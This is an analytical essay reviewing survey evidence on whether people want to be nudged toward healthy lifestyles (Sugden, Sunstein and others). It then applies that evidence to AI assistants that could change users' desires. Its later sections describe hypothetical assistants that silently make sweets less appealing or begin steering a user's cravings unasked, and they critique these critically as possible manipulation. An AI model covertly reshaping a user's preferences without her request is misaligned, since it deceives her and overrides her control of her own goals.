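Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the phrase. On one reading, a person's judgment is what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, which economists call her latent preferences. Sugden imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and believes he is eating sensibly. An expert may think a better-informed Bill would eat less fat. But at least until he has a heart attack, the real Bill doesn't consider his diet a mistake, so a nudge away from it does not help him by his own judgment.

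Sugden also doubts that anyone can find out what people's latent preferences are. Thaler and Sunstein infer from the harm obesity does that people who overeat must be making errors in reasoning, but they don't identify those errors. Even if a planner could remove every error, she might not find one consistent preference. A customer who makes no mistakes might still take whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, and then the canteen manager can't use her preferences to decide which dessert to put there.

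On the other reading, the person already agrees that she is making a mistake. Thaler once put out a bowl of cashew nuts before dinner, saw his guests spoiling their appetites, and took the bowl to the kitchen. The guests thanked him because they had wished they weren't eating the nuts. Sugden accepts that a nudge can meet the standard in such cases, but he thinks they are far less common than Thaler and Sunstein need them to be.

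To show why, Sugden imagines a questionnaire for Jane, an overweight customer who knows what dieticians advise and usually chooses cake over fruit. It offers her eight explanations for her choice, and only one is that she resolves not to have cake and then can't resist it. Others are that she loves sweet food and doesn't much want to live to a great age, that she will eat better when she is older, that her friends eat just as much sugar, or that experts keep changing their advice. A psychologist could suspect a bias behind each of these answers, but Jane would be defending her choice rather than admitting a mistake. She may have no higher-order desire to stop wanting cake. Sugden conjectures that most people would defend their choices in this way, but he offers no survey data.

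Sugden objects to advocates presenting paternalistic policies as help that people have asked for. He is not arguing against nudging itself, which a government might do because healthy food is good for people whatever they think, or because their illnesses cost other people money.

### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein replied in 2018 that he and Thaler had never meant the standard to rebut the charge of paternalism. They accept a mild paternalism about means, like that of a satellite navigation device, which picks the route to a destination the driver chooses. He also argued that many people already know what they want. One of his examples is Edna, a professor who thinks her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets around to joining, and is glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically. She had judged her interests correctly, so nobody needs to speculate about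 what she would want if she were ideally rational. Cases like hers suggest that the standard applies to more cases than Sugden allows. Sunstein concedes that it gives less guidance when people had no prior preference, or when the nudge itself changes what they want, since they may then be content whichever way it steered them.

To test Sugden's conjecture, Sunstein asked about 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether they had any self-control issue. Seventy percent said they did and 22% disagreed. He called this a preliminary test, and it doesn't quite address the conjecture. He began the question by telling respondents that many people have such an issue, large or small, and he asked about eating, smoking, drinking and saving together. Someone could therefore agree because she saves too little, even if she stands by her choice to eat cake. A closer test would ask people who had just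 bought cake why they bought it.

Sunstein also treated Sugden's title as an empirical question and answered it with a yes, because strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia endorse nudges toward healthy lifestyles. His argument from the surveys can be set out in steps:

1. Most people approve of policies that nudge the public toward healthier choices.
2. A person who approves of such a policy wants it to steer her own choices.
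3. A person who wants a nudge to steer her own choices judges that it would make her better off.
4. So most people judge that these nudges would make them better off.

The surveys support step 1 well, at least for labels and information campaigns. Step 3 is reasonable for diet and exercise, but not for every nudge, since a person may want to be nudged toward organ donation for other people's sake. Step 2 is the main difficulty, because the surveys asked respondents whether they approved of a policy but didn't ask whether they wanted it applied to themselves.

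People may approve of a nudge for reasons other than wanting it for themselves. A parent may be thinking of her children, and a taxpayer of the cost of treating diabetes. Suppose a canteen has 100 customers, of whom 60 never buy dessert and 40 usually do. If all 60 approve of moving the desserts to the back, and only 10 of the other 40 do, the approval rate is 70%. Yet three-quarters of the dessert buyers, whom the manager hopes to influence, don't approve. People can also want a nudge for themselves but object to the government imposing it. Someone who pays for an app that stops her from ordering takeaway food may be appalled at the idea of a government doing the same.

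Sunstein acknowledged that it might be better to ask people whether they themselves would like to be nudged, but he thought that general approval strongly suggests they would. He added that Jung and Mellers had found support when they asked the more specific question. Their experiment and an earlier one by the psychologists Cornwell and Krantz are the obvious places to look for evidence on step 2.

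### "You" or "people in general"

Cornwell and Krantz (2014) gave 85 Americans the rationale for four government policies. For example, half read that "you" will drive less when you need to pay more for gasoline, and the other half read the same sentence about "people". The "you" version also asked respondents to think about how they themselves tend to make decisions. Support on a seven-point scale was about 0.6 points lower in the "you" version. In a second experiment, with 296 people and 16 policies, support was about 0.4 points lower in that version.

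The details suggest that the difference in support reflects doubts about whether the policy would work, rather than a tendency to support policies for others that people would not want for themselves. Respondents who read about "you" thought the policy less likely to achieve its goals, and this belief accounted statistically for the difference. They did not expect more unintended consequences. Psychologists have long known that people consider others easier to influence than themselves, so respondents may have thought that higher prices would change other drivers' habits but not their own.

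The second experiment included versions with no rationale, and these got about as much support as the "you" versions. So mentioning "people" seems to have raised support, while mentioning "you" did not clearly lower it. Most of the policies were taxes, fines, subsidies or penalties. Only three of the 16 were clearly nudges: an organ donation default, a rule that estate agents list energy-efficient homes first, and a rule that shops put healthy food at eye level.

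In a check question that bears more directly on step 2, Cornwell and Krantz asked respondents in the same experiment whether they had been thinking about the policy's effect on themselves or on people in general. On average, respondents had thought more about people in general, even when they read the version written about "you". An ordinary approval survey doesn't mention respondents at all, so they are probably also thinking more about people in general.

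Jung and Mellers found no overall effect of this kind. In their survey of 800 people, they described defaults and information policies in terms of either "you" and your benefits or "people" and the benefits to all members of society. Averaged over the descriptions of costs and benefits, support on a scale from −3 to +3 was 0.18 in the personal version and 0.20 in the societal one for defaults, and 1.68 and 1.69 for information. A difference as large as Cornwell and Krantz's should have been visible in a sample this size. More empathetic respondents reportedly preferred the societal version, but the published coefficient has the opposite sign, so that result is hard to rely on.

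The results may differ because Jung and Mellers tested nudges, while Cornwell and Krantz tested mainly incentives. They may also differ because Jung and Mellers changed only the pronouns and beneficiaries, and never told participants to think about their own decisions. If people think about the public by default, reading "you" a few times may not be enough to make them think about themselves instead.

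The level of support matters as much to Sunstein's argument as the lack of a difference. People supported informational nudges aimed at "you", but their average support for defaults aimed at "you" was barely above zero. None of the ten policies concerned diet, exercise, smoking or drinking. Jung and Mellers' results therefore provide some evidence for step 2 for informational nudges in other areas, but very little for the automatic nudges Sugden had in mind.

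### Asking people about their own behavior

Gold and colleagues designed their study with Thaler and Sunstein's standard in mind. They told 872 Americans and 843 Britons about five measures that policymakers had used, one each for exercise, diet, smoking, alcohol and personal finance. Half the respondents read about measures whose workings were easy to identify, such as traffic-light labels on food. The others read about less obvious ones, such as smaller plates, or straight beer glasses that make it easier to judge how much one has drunk. Respondents rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable it was to use each method "to change your behavior". They also rated how much they wanted to change their behavior in this way, and how likely the method was to change it for the better.

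The table gives the average ratings, including those from a later question about the whole population. The last column gives the share of variation in acceptability that wanting to change by this method accounts for on its own.

| Subject | Acceptable to use on me | Would improve my behavior | Would improve the population's behavior | Variation explained by wanting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 7.28 | 5.02 | 4.78 | 14% |
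| Diet | 6.97 | 5.47 | 5.64 | 22% |
| Smoking | 6.55 | 4.79 | 5.24 | 8% |
| Alcohol | 6.53 | 4.01 | 4.27 | 8% |
| Finance | 4.72 | 3.84 | 4.20 | 39% |

On average, people accepted the health measures even when asked explicitly about themselves, which is better evidence for Sunstein than any approval rate. The easily identified measures averaged 6.96 and the less obvious ones 5.86, both above the midpoint of 5. Ratings were almost the same whether researchers, advertisers or the government had designed the measures, perhaps because the instructions assured everyone that the methods would help people make the best decisions for their own health and wellbeing.

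But people can accept a measure without wanting it for themselves. Respondents rated the alcohol measures 6.53 for acceptability but only 4.01 for the chance of improving their own drinking. Many of them probably drank little and had nothing to change, so by "acceptable" they may have meant only that they wouldn't mind. For each of the four health subjects, how much people wanted to change by a given method explained less than a quarter of the variation in acceptability. Among the 247 smokers, it explained 17% of the variation for the smoking measures, twice the figure for the whole sample, which suggests that wanting to change matters more for acceptability among people who have a habit to break.

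Gold and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that people who expected a measure to work tended to want it, and that this helped to explain why they found it acceptable. They conclude that, in a sense, people accept nudges because the nudges will make them better off by their own judgment. The ratings fit that account, but expected success and wanting were so closely correlated (0.62 to 0.85) that respondents may hardly have distinguished between them. People who liked a measure for any reason may also have rated it well on every question.

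Finance was the exception. When asked at the end which decisions should be free of psychological methods, 63% of respondents picked investment and 53% picked saving. Gold and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone agrees on what a healthy diet is, whereas the right investment depends on how much risk a person is willing to take. That would fit the standard, since a single nudge is less likely to suit everyone's judgment where goals differ. But distrust of banks could also explain the low ratings, because one of the two finance measures let a bank decide how to invest people's money unless they filled in paperwork to stop it.

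Gold and colleagues also cite two field experiments whose organizers asked people about a default they had experienced themselves. At a conference, making the vegetarian lunch the default raised the share who chose it from 13% to 89%, and 90% of those exposed approved of the change. When adjustable desks in an office were set to standing height, the share of people standing rose from 1.8% to 13.1%. Only a thin majority of employees, 56.5%, found it acceptable to be unconsciously influenced in this way, even though the nudge was very mild.

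### Support from people who don't need the help

Support for measures against smoking and alcohol does not seem to be mostly a wish for help with one's own habit, since smokers and regular drinkers tend to support them less than other people do. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours*, a review of 200 studies published up to April 2011, found that current smokers were less likely than former smokers and nonsmokers to support tobacco control. In most of the studies that examined this for alcohol, regular drinkers were less likely than others to support intrusive measures.

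There is much less evidence on diet and exercise, the subjects of Sugden's dispute with Sunstein. Only six studies compared attitudes with people's own habits or weight, and four of them found no significant association. Of the other two, one found that heavier people were more supportive of restricting food advertising and fast food in schools, and the other found that they were less positive about food labels.

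*A scoping review of studies applying the Nuffield’s ‘intervention ladder’ framework* (Ramamoorthy, Muhajarine and Gauvin, 2025) adds some newer evidence from 15 publications on diet and physical activity. People with less healthy diets and people who commute by car were less supportive of measures aimed at them. One of the 15 publications is the earlier review, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

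Very little of this research is about nudges. Of the interventions in the 2013 review, 64% restricted or removed choices and 26% used incentives or disincentives. A smoking ban restricts smokers' choices and a graphic warning doesn't, so smokers have a reason to oppose the ban that doesn't apply to the warning. Nonsmokers also benefit from a ban by breathing cleaner air, so their support may not come from a wish to control other people's behavior. The review shows that approval can come mainly from people whom a policy doesn't target, but it doesn't show how often this happens with nudges.

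Step 2 holds for some people and some nudges. People generally accept health nudges aimed at themselves, but a national approval rate combines people who want help, people who don't mind and people who want others to change. A survey would separate these groups if it asked each person whether she approves of a policy, whether it would affect her and whether she wants it to.

### What majority approval can justify

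Even if step 2 fails, a government may still care that most people approve. Reisch and Sunstein suggest three reasons it should. Approval shows whether a policy is politically feasible, it can serve as "a kind of permission slip", and if crowds are sometimes wise, it may be some evidence that the policy is good. They expressly deny that public opinion settles the economic, scientific or ethical questions.

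Approval is most useful for judging whether a policy is feasible, where it doesn't matter why people approve. Even then it can mislead, because opinions change once a policy is in force. The 2013 review reports that support for smoking bans rose after governments introduced them, especially among smokers. Support for some alcohol policies fell over time.

Approval is evidence that a policy is right only if people's mistakes cancel out. If 1,001 people each independently have a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about a 74% chance, but if each has a 49% chance, the majority's chance falls to about 26%. Respondents' mistakes about nudges often lean in the same direction. Many people overrate information and underrate changes such as smaller portions, and surveying more of them won't correct that. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer, which is doubtful when people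 disagree about how to weigh their health against the pleasure of eating cake.

The comparison with a permission slip also raises the problem of who can consent for whom. A parent who signs one for a school trip has authority only over her own child. If 70% of people approve of a default, it is not obvious that they have given permission for the other 30%. Defenders of nudging can reply that democracies constantly act on majority approval, often through taxes and bans that dissenters cannot escape, whereas dissenters can opt out of a nudge. Some choice architecture is also unavoidable, and leaving the cake at the front of the counter overrides the wishes of people who would rather see fruit there.

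This reply is more convincing for arrangements that somebody has to choose anyway than for additions such as a warning or a campaign. Opting out also protects only people who notice the nudge and act to avoid it. Gerver and colleagues' donation default worked just as well on people who had refused to be nudged, so the option to opt out is a weak substitute for consent.

A government could instead ask for consent to some nudges, for example by sending text-message reminders only to people who sign up, but it can't do this for the layout of a shop that everyone uses. Public consultation, which Sunstein and Reisch recommend, might be a substitute. Rafaï and colleagues tested whether it makes nudges more acceptable by asking participants to rate four of them, including a lower default amount of sugar in a university's coffee machines and software that tracked employees' working hours. Some participants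 read that the organization had decided on each nudge in consultation with representatives of the people affected. This did not reliably raise acceptability, and in some cases it may have lowered it. Participants only read about a consultation and did not take part in one, so the result is weak evidence about whether real participation would help. Even if representatives agree to a nudge, they have not obtained each person's consent.

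Another objection is that survey answers are quick reactions to a sentence or two, and too poorly informed to justify anything. In Sunstein's forced-choice questions, information about effectiveness changed some people's minds, but most kept their original preference. Gold and colleagues found that arguments also had a small effect. Average acceptability was 6.64 when respondents read only why a measure should work and 6.26 when they read only how it might backfire. That suggests fairly stable opinions, but the arguments hardly changed how well people expected the measures to work, so this was not a strong test. Democracies count the votes of poorly informed people too, but an election gives voters time to hear both sides and they can reverse the result at the next one.

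### A bill of rights for nudging

In their 2019 book *Trusting Nudges*, Sunstein and Reisch set out limits that a government should respect even when a nudge is popular. They call these limits a bill of rights for nudging. The main principles are that nudges must:

- serve legitimate ends
- respect individual rights
- fit people's values and interests
- not manipulate people
- be transparent rather than hidden

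The Mandarin's *Cass Sunstein's Bill of Rights for Nudging* reports a talk in which Sunstein said that the legitimate ends of a nudge exclude religious or political favoritism and any attempt by a government to entrench itself. He said a government needs a very strong justification for a nudge that conflicts with people's values, and that a nudge must not violate individual rights even if the majority supports it.

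Sunstein presents the principles as partly universal because they reflect values that he and Reisch found in surveys across many countries. The principles match the broad pattern of approval, but several survey results conflict with them. Majorities in Italy, Australia, Brazil and South Africa approved of subliminal advertising, which the rule against manipulation is supposed to exclude. Copenhagen Business School's *Researchers*, a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a ballot that prints some candidates' names in large bold type and others in small, illegible type. Few people would defend that ballot, yet a bare majority of Americans approved of listing incumbents first, which may also win them votes.

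The bill of rights therefore needs support from ethical arguments as well as surveys. A right that depended on majority approval would give minorities little protection anyway. So a government can't defend a nudge just by citing its approval rate, even by Sunstein and Reisch's own principles.

The requirement that nudges fit people's values and interests comes closest to the standard that Sugden criticized, and it has the same ambiguity. *Review of BPP ethical frameworks* (2021), which compares eight sets of guidelines for behavioral policy, lists this requirement under "public acceptability". But a nudge can be acceptable to the public and still conflict with the values of many of the people it steers. To find out whether it does, a government would have to ask those people. The canteen manager's noon reminder avoids this problem because she sends it only to customers who have signed up.

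## What the surveys suggest about AI that changes what users want

The canteen manager sends everyone on her list the same noon reminder. An AI assistant could write a different reminder for each customer, keep whichever wording worked, and over some months reduce a customer's taste for pudding. Nobody wrote the nudge surveys with such a system in mind. Newer surveys about AI fill part of the gap, but they mostly cover what AI does for people rather than how it changes what they want.

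### What people think of AI that advises and persuades

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans how acceptable they found different uses of AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The full list had 100 uses, and each person rated 12. Several of them involve a person's habits, tastes or opinions:

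| Use of AI | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Managing grocery needs and placing automatic orders | 5.74 |
| Analyzing your personality and suggesting ways to improve yourself | 4.99 |
| Choosing all your news, entertainment and social media | 4.86 |
| Making decisions about your development goals and learning priorities | 4.22 |
| Tracking all your actions to give better personalized help | 4.00 |
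| Giving dietary advice without a health professional | 3.84 |
| Giving advice that you follow though no human can understand the reasoning | 3.06 |
| Deciding which friends you keep | 2.21 |
| Deciding whom you vote for | 2.11 |

Only about 70 people rated each use, so small differences mean little. The larger differences suggest that people are comfortable with AI that runs errands or offers suggestions, and much less comfortable with AI that picks their friends or their candidate. Letting AI decide on personal goals was rated in between, slightly above the neutral point of 4. But in every item the person has chosen to use the AI, so the ratings don't show what people think of AI influence they didn't ask for.

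Health tools that people consult voluntarily are popular. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) described five of them to 97 people, including a lifestyle coach, a tool that suggests tasty but healthier foods, and one that personalizes meals. On average, about 84% thought such a tool should be developed, and about three-quarters said they would use it. For the meal-personalizing tool, the figures were 93% and 85%.

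The gap between supporting a tool and wanting to use it was larger in an April 2026 survey of 200 American adults. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) described four situations at home or in a hospital, each with either a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a robot operated by a person. Participants rated whether they would seek out each service, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings for being glad it existed for others were on average 0.20 higher than their ratings for seeking it out themselves. The gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.23 across the 12 scenarios.

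In the scenario closest to steering, the agent detects that someone is overwhelmed with work and suggests a break. Participants were less willing to seek out this agent than one that gives directions in a hospital or one that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls.

The gap resembles the one between approving of a nudge and wanting it for oneself, but it doesn't show that people want AI to influence others but not themselves. The question about others covered only people who wanted the service, which made it easy to agree. Mathur and colleagues also point out that people who don't seek a service may not need it. The result suggests that asking whether an AI tool should exist is an unreliable way to estimate demand for it.

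**Persuasion.** People object more when the AI is trying to change their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade, and it used either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The table gives the effect of each factor on seven-point scales:

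| Rating | Persuading, not informing (US / UK) | Chatbot, not human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |

Using a chatbot reduced the campaign's acceptability about as much as trying to persuade people did, but it added far less to the sense of threat. People seem to have disliked the chatbot mainly for reasons other than pressure. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people think political conversation is a job for humans. The two researchers had expected persuasion by a chatbot to be judged more harshly than the sum of the two separate effects, but it wasn't. In Britain, some of the combined effects were smaller than that sum.

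Using a chatbot instead of a human had no clear effect on people's willingness to take part in the conversation. So people can disapprove of AI persuasion and still be as ready to talk to an AI as to a human. An assistant that helps a user with her own goal is also very different from a campaign that opposes her views, so we can infer little about health or shopping assistants from the size of these effects.

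Evidence on AI nudges that adapt to the individual is even thinner. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026) reports a trial in which 15 people read nudges that an AI system generated for them. Eleven gave the nudge 5 out of 5 when asked whether it was helpful and appropriate for their situation, and the other four gave it 4. The researchers recruited participants through university networks and local community channels, and all participants rated the nudge only after reading it.

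None of these researchers asked whether an AI system may change what its user wants, and a survey that includes this question is hard to find. The closest questions are about goals or self-improvement, which people can pursue without any change in what they want.

Any such survey could also become outdated quickly. Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a new sample of the same size in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT (*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, 2025). The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in various kinds of decision-making rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%.

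### When findings about nudges would carry over

Using the nudge surveys to predict attitudes to AI that changes desires requires assuming that three differences don't matter much. The surveys asked about influencing choices rather than desires, about fixed policies, and mostly about governments.

Defenders of nudging rely heavily on the freedom to opt out. A customer who gets fruit by default can still ask for pudding, and she has a reason to if she craves it. If an AI assistant removes the craving, she can still order pudding but no longer has any reason to, so the freedom to opt out protects her much less.

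The line between changing what people do and changing what they want is blurry. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that changing people's behavior often changes their preferences, because each influences the other. After a year of fruit by default, some customers may come to prefer fruit. Some of the nudges that people approved of in surveys may therefore change desires too. But the survey items didn't mention this, so approval of the default is weak evidence that people approve of the new taste.

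Behavior and attitudes can also change separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which talking to an AI system raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. The effects on behavior did not correlate with the effects on attitudes. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while behavior changed mainly among those who already did. These experiments concern persuasion, not approval, but they show why findings about one kind of influence may not hold for the other. A user might welcome help acting on a desire she already has but resent an attempt to give her a new one.

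**Fixed and adaptive influence.** Survey respondents judge a nudge as it is described to them. "The canteen makes fruit the default" describes the whole policy, because every customer gets the same one. An adaptive assistant may send a user an encouraging message on Monday, mention diabetes on Tuesday and compare her with her sister on Wednesday, depending on what worked before. She could approve of an assistant that "helps you eat better" but object to being compared with her sister. Researchers could describe the limits on what the assistant may try, but they would then be measuring approval of those limits rather than of the individual messages.

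Influence is harder to scrutinize in private. Journalists and customers can inspect a canteen counter and complain about it, but if an assistant influences each user differently in a private conversation, no user can tell whether her treatment is typical.

**Governments and companies.** Most nudge surveys asked about governments, but companies run most AI assistants. The surveys that compared the two give no simple rule for adjusting the results. Evers and colleagues found that people were happier for the food industry to rearrange shelves than for policy makers to do so, but Bang and colleagues found that a perceived financial motive made people less pleased with a change. It is reasonable to suspect such a motive behind AI assistants run by companies. Franklin and colleagues note that companies design commercial recommendation systems to get users to click, buy or stay longer. By repeatedly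 showing people what holds their attention, such systems can gradually change what people like.

Given these differences, approval rates from the nudge surveys can't be used to estimate approval of AI. The factors that raise or lower approval are more likely to carry over, and some of them already appear in the AI studies. Among Eriksson and colleagues' respondents, perceived benefit particularly strongly predicted acceptance of personal uses of AI, much as people accept nudges whose purpose they like. The penalty for persuasion in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment fits the usual preference for informing people over steering them.

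### Approval after the influence has worked

Suppose an assistant makes a user stop craving sweets, and the developer then asks whether she is glad. She probably says yes, since she no longer misses them. But she might also have said yes if the assistant had made her love sweets and stop worrying about her health. Her approval comes partly from the change, so using it to justify the change is circular.

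A user's approval of a change in what she wants is useful evidence that the change is good for her only if she would probably have disapproved of a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially thinks the change is equally likely to be good or bad for her. If, asked afterward, she would approve of 90% of good changes and 85% of bad ones, her approval raises the observer's confidence that the change is good only from 50% to 51%. If, asked beforehand, she would approve of 80% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, her approval raises that confidence to 73%. In this example, her earlier approval is better evidence, even though she is more likely to approve of a good change if asked afterward.

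Some experimental evidence suggests that using an AI system changes people's later preferences for it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants said whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger for sharing emotions in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The assigned partner also affected this later preference among people who had first asked for a human.

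Most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from people who became less keen on AI after talking to a human. Among those assigned to the AI, about 68% had chosen AI beforehand, and that share barely changed. Among those assigned to a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. These before-and-after comparisons are rough because the two questions were worded differently. The people who talked to a human had found their partner much less judgmental than they expected, by about one standard deviation.

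Shi and colleagues also ran a month-long study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. This time, preferences shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on users' later approval, because the shift came from ordinary daily use rather than from an immediate reaction to one chat.

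Surveys that people answer after using AI may have the same problem. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use of AI generally found it more acceptable, with a median correlation of 0.34 for personal uses. People are more likely to try a tool they already approve of, but trying it may also make them approve of it more, and the survey can't separate these effects. The 15 people who praised their adaptive nudges had also just received them, though one short message is unlikely to have changed their desires much.

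People sometimes change their minds for good reason. The people who found a human stranger less judgmental than they expected had learned something, so their second preference was probably better informed than their first. Support for smoking bans also rose after governments introduced them, perhaps because smokers found the bans bearable, or perhaps because they got used to something they still had reason to dislike. In Wachner and colleagues' study, participants who only imagined a default expected to feel worse than those who experienced one actually felt. Approval beforehand can therefore be too low as well as too high.

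It helps to ask users about a change both before and after it happens. If a user agreed in advance, her contentment a year later shows that the result didn't disappoint her, but if she refused, it shows very little. The first question has to come early, because after months of conversation an assistant may already have influenced what she would agree to.

### Influences a user would want but not notice

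The argument for allowing an unnoticed influence is that people often dislike their own desires. If autonomy means acting on the desires one endorses, then secretly reducing someone's hunger, as in Felsen and colleagues' example, can make her more autonomous. Requiring that she notice the influence could leave her with a craving she doesn't want.

Felsen and colleagues also describe the opposite case. An employee would be richer if she joined a savings plan, but joining conflicts with her considered beliefs about investing. If her employer steered her into the plan by changing how it presents the options, it would be working against her values, even if it made her richer. An outside observer might see no difference between her and a colleague who had always meant to join. So the argument from higher-order desires works only if whoever designs the influence knows what those desires are.

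Franklin and colleagues distinguish between people's preferences about which preferences to have and their preferences about how their preferences change. They call the first kind meta-preferences, which correspond to higher-order desires. A user may want to stop craving sweets, but through her own efforts or at least by a method she understands. Secretly removing the craving would satisfy the first wish and violate the second. Franklin and colleagues therefore separate permissible preference change from manipulation. They also warn against automatically prioritizing higher-order desires, since a weak wish to be healthier shouldn't override a strong love of chocolate.

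Much of the objection to covert influence disappears if the user authorizes it in advance. Someone trying to quit smoking can ask her husband to hide her cigarettes and not say where. She doesn't notice him hiding them, but she knows about the plan and can call it off. An AI assistant could likewise get a user's agreement to a method for making sweets less appealing, then choose when to use it. The user still couldn't easily check what the assistant was doing.

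### Five ways to reduce a craving

Suppose a user wants to crave sweets less. Five assistants could each respond differently, and the evidence supports predictions about some of them much better than about others. The fifth assistant starts work before the user mentions her craving.

| What the assistant does | What the surveys predict | What is extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons to eat fewer sweets when she asks | High approval | That people feel the same about reasons tailored to her and aimed at the craving itself |
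| Sends reminders that she set up | High approval, as she shares the goal and keeps control | That approval survives when the assistant adapts the wording and timing |
| Leaves sweets out of her grocery order unless she adds them, and tells her so | Less approval than for reasons, but more if she wants the result | That people accept a default intended to change her tastes |
| Silently makes sweets less appealing, for example with duller pictures | Divided opinion, with more acceptance if she trusts the developer | That people judge a hidden change in desire as they judge a hidden influence on choice |
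| Starts reducing the craving although she never asked | Objections from people who don't share the goal | How people who do share it would react |

The first two predictions are the safest, because people like information more than defaults and accept nudges more readily when they already want to do what the nudge encourages. The popularity of the health tools that Mun and colleagues described also supports these predictions, as does the fairly high rating for AI that suggests ways to improve oneself. However, the first assistant may not do much, because calorie labels barely change what people eat and a user who already wants to stop craving sweets probably knows why she should.

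It also matters whether the user or the AI starts the conversation. A reminder that the user scheduled is different from an assistant that steps in when it sees her open a bakery's website. People showed little interest in an agent that notices stress and suggests a break, so they may not want assistants to step in unasked, but that survey didn't include an otherwise identical agent that waits for a request.

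The evidence on the grocery default is mixed. Automatic grocery orders were among the highest-rated items on Eriksson and colleagues' list, but few people in the German survey fully accepted an online supermarket that filled their carts with climate-friendly food. This is probably because the AI placing the automatic orders buys what the user wants, while the supermarket had its own aim. A user who asked for help with sweets is closer to the first case. But if the default works partly by changing her tastes, she should know that, and nobody has tested whether disclosing it would put people off.

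Opinion about the silent assistant is the hardest to predict. Many Europeans approved of subliminal health advertising, Petrescu and colleagues found no clear objection to measures that work without people being aware of them, and Niker and colleagues found that trust made respondents more welcoming even of a subliminal app. These results count against the idea that nearly everyone would reject a covert influence. But in each case the respondents had just read an explanation of the influence, and the silent assistant's user gets none. People who accept a hidden influence in a survey may be angry to discover one on their own phones.

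Survey results about the fifth assistant could be misleading because its goal is healthy. Asked whether an AI should help people eat fewer sweets, many respondents would think of the benefits and say yes. But the assistant would treat users who dislike their craving the same as users who are happy to have a sweet tooth, so it would be luck if a particular user wanted the change. The closest item in the AI surveys, letting AI make decisions about one's personal development goals, scored 4.22, well below the 4.99 for suggestions. Even in that item, the person has handed the decision over to the AI.

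One experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers could describe the same reduction in craving to everyone and vary separately whether the user requested it, whether she knows when it is happening, and whether the developer profits. They could survey people who have the craving and want to lose it, people who have it and want to keep it, and people who never had it. The current evidence suggests that the request would have a large effect on approval, but the effect of awareness could be anywhere from zero to decisive.

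### Developer rules and choice engines

Some developers, including OpenAI, publish rules on how their models may influence users. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models follow a chain of command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply, and do not pursue the good of humanity as they see it. A model that follows instructions this way should not behave like the fifth assistant.

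The first two assistants easily fit OpenAI's rules, and so does the third if the user agreed to the default. For these three and the fifth, the rules roughly match the public opinion we would expect from the surveys. The rules are probably stricter than public opinion about the silent assistant, because hiding the method from the user could count as manipulation even if she wants the result. Many survey respondents tolerate hidden influence for a healthy purpose.

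Such rules are harder to apply when a user's instructions conflict with her values. Suppose she tells the assistant on Sunday that she wants to crave sweets less, then on Thursday tells it to order a chocolate cake. The order is more recent, but the earlier statement may be a better guide to what she values. Ordering the cake without comment follows her instruction, refusing takes away her control, and making the cake page look unappetizing is covert steering. Asking whether she still wants the cake respects both statements, though the assistant may irritate her if it asks repeatedly. Nudge surveys can't settle what the assistant should do, because they asked about a person's choice at one moment, not about conflicts between her earlier and later wishes.

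People are also less glad of a change when they think the motive is financial. OpenAI says it intends to optimize its models' responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which should help if users believe it. But they can't verify how the company trains its models by reading their own conversations. The commitment also requires a way to distinguish beneficial time from the rest. If a developer does this by asking users afterward whether they enjoyed the time, the circularity returns, because an assistant that makes people want to spend more time with it would score well.

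Sunstein has proposed AI "choice engines" that would help people choose products such as cars and appliances. Such an engine could use information about a buyer to recommend a car and correct for common mistakes, such as ignoring fuel costs, while leaving her free to buy another. Of the five assistants, it is closest to the first and third. The nudge surveys are a better guide to this proposal than to the others because the engine influences the buyer's choices and takes her tastes as given. That changes if the engine also infers her tastes from her purchases. When those purchases partly reflect its earlier recommendations, it will count some of its own influence as her preferences.

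*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI should abandon choice architecture and ask questions that help people think for themselves, instead of steering them toward outcomes somebody else has picked. The popularity of deliberative nudges suggests that many people would like such an assistant. But well-chosen questions can also lead someone to a particular answer. In the craving example, the assistant could usefully start by asking the user whether she wants to stop wanting sweets or only to eat fewer of them. Her answer would show, before the assistant tried to influence her, whether she wanted her desires changed at all.
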